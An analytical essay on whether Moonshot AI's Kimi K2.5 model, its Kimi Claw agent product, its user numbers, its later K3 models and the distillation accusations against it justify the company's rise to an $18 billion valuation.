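Moonshot's main releases between its December round and the March talks were the Kimi K2.5 model and a product called Kimi Claw. If better technology explains the rise in its valuation from $4.3 billion to $18 billion, the evidence should be in how well they worked and how many people used them.

### What Kimi K2.5 could do

Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January and described it a few days later in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026). The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. Much of it consists of 384 groups of parameters called experts, and it uses eight of them for each token. This reduces the computation needed for an answer, though the chips still have to hold the whole model in memory.

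Moonshot built K2.5 from a version of K2 saved near the end of training, then trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. K2.5 can therefore work from screenshots, charts and video as well as text.

The main new feature was Agent Swarm. An agent normally works through a task one step at a time, which is slow for jobs like finding the same facts about fifty companies. In a swarm, a lead agent splits the job among helpers that work at the same time. Kimi's launch post gave a maximum of 100 helpers and 1,500 tool calls, which are actions such as searching the web or running a program.

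Moonshot trained only the lead agent to do this and kept the helpers fixed. It rewarded the lead agent when the whole task succeeded, and early in training it added two smaller rewards. One was for creating helpers, which discouraged the lead agent from doing everything itself, and the other was for finished subtasks, which discouraged it from creating helpers with nothing useful to do.

Moonshot measured speed by counting only the slowest helper's steps at each stage. If three helpers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 30 steps, although a customer charged by the token would pay for all 52. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm raised K2.5's score from 72.7% to 79.0%. It also finished wide searches up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent.

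The table gives some of the results Moonshot published for K2.5 and the leading American models of the time.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 50.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 77.1 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 63.2 |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 60.6 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 37.8 |
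| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 76.8 | 80.9 | 80.0 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 50.8 | 59.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
| GDPVal-AA (professional tasks) | 41.0 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 35.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96.1 | 92.8 | 100 | 95.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 36.9 | 44.1 | 38.9 | 72.1 |

K2.5 did best at research with tools and was weaker at practical programming. Claude Opus 4.5 beat it on seven of the nine coding tests in the technical report and lost on the other two, which were sets of competition-style problems. The Decoder also ranked K2.5 ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on agent tasks but behind Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on software engineering.

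Moonshot chose these tests and ran some of its rivals' models itself, which probably made K2.5 look better in some comparisons. On a test of operating a computer, Moonshot recorded 63.3% for K2.5 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. The two models were close on most other tests, so the 8.6% more likely reflects how Moonshot set up the test than GPT-5.2's ability. Moonshot also wrote that K2.5 easily beat GPT-5.2 on BrowseComp, citing a score of 74.9% that K2.5 reached by periodically clearing old material from its working memory. Without that technique, K2.5 scored 60.6%, below GPT-5.2's reported 65.8%.

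K2.5 improved modestly on most tests over K2 Thinking, Moonshot's previous reasoning model. It scored 87.6% on a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 84.5%, and 85.0% on a coding test, up from 82.6%. Its largest gain among the published comparisons was on the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, from 23.9% to 31.5%.

Small gains can still matter a lot to customers who use agents. If a task has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 36% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time will finish 67%. A few points could therefore make an agent worth paying for, although the published scores do not show whether this was true of K2.5.

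Better evidence comes from Cursor, an American company that makes programming software. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on K2.5, as Moonshot confirmed on 20 March in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor's business depends on how well its models write code, so it had good reason to choose carefully. But it could only choose among models whose weights it could get, and it added a lot of its own training. Its choice suggests that K2.5 was among the best open-weight models for building a coding model, but doesn't show that it was among the best models overall.

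In March, Johnston and Incera (2026) wrote in *Generative AI Digest* that new models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot were rapidly closing the gap with Western models on specialized tests, particularly in coding and agent work. K2.5 therefore helps explain why investors would pay more for Chinese model developers in general, but not why they would prefer Moonshot to the other two.

### OpenClaw and Kimi Claw

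OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. Johnston and Incera called OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the loudest AI story of February. An OpenClaw agent remembers earlier conversations and can run tasks on a schedule, but the user has to install it, connect it to a model and leave the computer on.

Moonshot announced Kimi Claw, a hosted version of OpenClaw, on 15 February, according to Dataconomy. It runs on Moonshot's servers, and people can use it through a web browser, with 40 gigabytes of storage and more than 5,000 add-on skills from OpenClaw's community. Setup takes about a minute and automatically selects the K2.5 model, according to the product guide by Kimi (2026). The hosted version requires Moonshot's Allegretto subscription or a more expensive one, but people who already run OpenClaw can link it to Kimi for free.

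This gave Moonshot a reason to charge people who might not have paid for a chatbot. Someone who asks Kimi a few questions a day can manage with the free version, but an agent that reads the news every morning and writes a report every Friday uses tokens even when its owner is away. However, Moonshot does not own OpenClaw, and any other model developer could host it in the same way, so it was unclear how long the head start Moonshot gained from Kimi Claw would last.

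Kimi Claw also came too late to explain much of the first surge in revenue. The claim that sales over 20 days had exceeded those for all of 2025 appeared on 24 February, when the product was nine days old. OpenClaw may have contributed earlier, since its users could connect their own agents to K2.5 and pay Moonshot for the tokens. When the $18 billion valuation was reported, Kimi Claw had existed for four weeks, too short a time to show whether its subscribers would stay.

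### Counting Kimi's users

The best outside evidence of demand for K2.5 comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process. Cheng reported that K2.5 had risen to third place, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

This ranking reflects what developers did rather than what Moonshot told investors, but it covers only traffic through OpenRouter, which leaves out the Kimi app, customers who buy directly from Moonshot and companies that run the model on their own servers. It also counts all tokens equally, whatever their price. Neither of the two models above K2.5 was its maker's most capable, so price and speed must have influenced the ranking as well as quality. Because OpenRouter makes it easy to change models, a high rank may not last.

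The Kimi app was doing much worse. It had once attracted more than 20 million monthly users, but by the end of 2025 it had about 9 million, according to Sacra. In early 2025, Yang Zhilin said that Kimi had passed 36 million monthly users, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on TMTPost. The 36 million and 9 million figures may not be comparable, because a company may count visitors to its website and other services as well as people who open its phone app.

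On any of these counts, Kimi was far behind the largest Chinese chatbots. In May 2026 ByteDance's Doubao had 382 million monthly users, Alibaba's Qwen 167 million and DeepSeek 130 million, according to the research firm QuestMobile (TechNode, 2026). QuestMobile counted only standalone AI apps, not assistants built into phones. It put the total for all such apps at 499 million people, but the top three add up to 679 million, so many people must use more than one.

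| Measure | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5 on OpenRouter, early 2026 | Third place | Tokens sent through one marketplace | Cheng |
| Paying Kimi users after K2.5 | Up fourfold | Moonshot's own count, given to investors | Cheng |
| Kimi monthly users, early 2025 | Over 36 million | Moonshot's own count | zhangxinyue |
| Kimi monthly users, before the decline | Over 20 million | Research firm's figure | Sacra |
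| Kimi monthly users, end of 2025 | About 9 million | Research firm's figure | Sacra |
| Doubao monthly users, May 2026 | 382 million | Standalone AI apps only | TechNode |

Moonshot could lose half its users and still sell more because most of those users had never paid. Before DeepSeek's rise, outside discussion of Kimi was largely about its marketing and how it acquired customers, according to Pandaily's *Under DeepSeek’s Impact, Moonshot AI Significantly Reduces Marketing Budget*. When DeepSeek reached 35 million daily users, Moonshot cut its marketing spending. People who had come because of the advertisements then had less reason to return, but Moonshot no longer had to pay to answer their questions.

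The new revenue came largely from customers who are not counted in the app figures. If 1% of 9 million app users paid $19 a month, Moonshot would earn about $20 million a year. One of the large business customers that prepaid for computing power could bring in as much. CnTechPost relayed a report that Moonshot's limits on API customers' tokens per minute tightened quickly after K2.5 came out, which suggests these customers wanted more than the company could supply.

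For an investor in March, the shrinking app was therefore a poor guide to revenue, though it remained a warning about customer loyalty.

### How long K3 stayed ahead

Moonshot released its next large model, Kimi K3, in July. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, about 2.7 times as many as K2.5, and could take in a million tokens at once. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of professional tasks and second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on office work. In January, K2.5 had ranked below Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier version of the professional test.

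Investors responded to K3's release by selling shares in companies that back Moonshot's competitors. SoftBank, which they often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell 9%, Fortune reported. K3's success supports the bet some made in the spring that Moonshot would keep improving, although they could not have known how good the model would be.

K3's lead over other open-weight models was brief. By October newer Chinese models had passed its July scores, according to Sacra. On 23 October Moonshot announced a successor, K3.1 Pro, and reclaimed ground on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3.1 Pro overtook a DeepSeek V4.1 model, Meta's Muse Wonder and MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi, a company best known for making phones. Franzen (2026) wrote in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had "dethroned" these models, so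 at least one of them had presumably been ahead of K3. K3 would therefore have led for at most 14 weeks.

K3.1 Pro also scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and K3.1 Pro's weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). By 4 December it was still among the strongest open-weight models but trailed the best closed ones by 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of that gap may have existed in October, since K3.1 Pro had not beaten every closed model then.

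EconoTimes also reported that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary American model. This reflects well on Moonshot's engineers, but it also means the American developer's lead at that level lasted only about three months, and Moonshot can expect its own leads to be just as short.

A particular model is therefore a less lasting asset than a patent or a mine might be. If a fund bought at $18 billion and planned to hold for five years, that would cover about 20 three-month periods. Moonshot would not need to lead in all of them, but it would have to stay close enough to the leading models to keep its customers. ARR growth may have paused after August, which would be consistent with Moonshot losing momentum as rivals passed K3.

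Some of what Moonshot spends on a model remains useful after the model loses its lead. Maier (2026) explained in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which covered hundreds of kinds of tasks. Moonshot had similarly turned K2 into K2.5 six months after K2's release. Reusing a base lets the company catch up with rivals without paying again for the most expensive part of training.

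Open weights make that asset less exclusive, because other companies can improve the same base model, as Cursor did with K2.5. Individuals can run K2.5 too, but Willison noted that it produced about 1.7 tokens a second on one enthusiast's Apple computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. A 1,000-token answer would take about ten minutes at that speed, so Moonshot's paying customers are much more likely to switch to another hosting company than to run the model at home.

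### The distillation accusations

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, and Lichtenberg (2026) described it as part of a long-running argument about the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

On 23 February, three weeks before the report on the $18 billion valuation, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. The announcement's totals for all three companies were 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for more than 150,000.

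Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so it accused the companies of breaking its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service. It wrote that Moonshot had sought Claude's abilities in agent work, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision. These were also the main selling points of K2.5, but every large developer was working on them, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of copying.

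The evidence that Moonshot was behind the accounts is more specific. Anthropic wrote that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. If that is accurate, coincidence is unlikely. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders could not check the match. Anthropic also had an interest in presenting the activity as serious, because it competes with Moonshot and used the announcement to argue for chip export controls.

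Anthropic did not show how much the exchanges improved Kimi. Even if they averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the 15 trillion that Moonshot used to turn K2 into K2.5. They could matter more than their share of tokens, because developers use much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples late in training, and a few billion tokens of good examples could noticeably improve an agent.

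Anthropic's announcement does not include a response from Moonshot. In its technical report, published three weeks earlier, Moonshot attributes the example answers used to refine K2.5 to K2, K2 Thinking and other in-house models. That account does not mention Claude. Moonshot wrote it before the accusation, so it is not a denial.

After K3's release, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Researchers soon objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The February accusation, by contrast, included counts and a stated basis for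 identifying Moonshot.

OpenAI made its own accusation of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Complaints from two competing companies are harder to dismiss than a complaint from one, because each company can see only how its own models are used. But both companies have a commercial interest in slowing Moonshot down.

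### Why the accusations matter for a listing

If Moonshot relied heavily on American models, its progress could slow as their owners get better at preventing copying. Anthropic wrote in February that it was strengthening its account checks and developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying. Investors would want to know how much of K3's quality came from Moonshot's own methods, because only those would be sure to help with the next model. K3.1 Pro's improvement suggests that Moonshot can still make progress, but it does not show where all the training examples came from.

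American penalties could do more immediate damage. Moonshot has many customers abroad, wants more Nvidia processors and has been asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for a share of their K3 revenue. Restrictions on dealing with the company could affect all three. Goldman Sachs and Bank of America, which are reportedly working on the IPO, would also have to comply. The sponsors need to investigate the accusations in any case, and Moonshot's prospectus will have to describe the risk if it is material.

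Investors did not seem very worried in the spring. MiniMax's shares reached their highest price in March, weeks after Anthropic had attributed almost four times as many exchanges to it as to Moonshot. Moonshot's valuation also kept rising after the White House accusation in July. But the named investors in Moonshot's 2026 rounds were mostly Chinese, and they have less to fear from American penalties than the international funds that a $3 billion to $5 billion offering may need.
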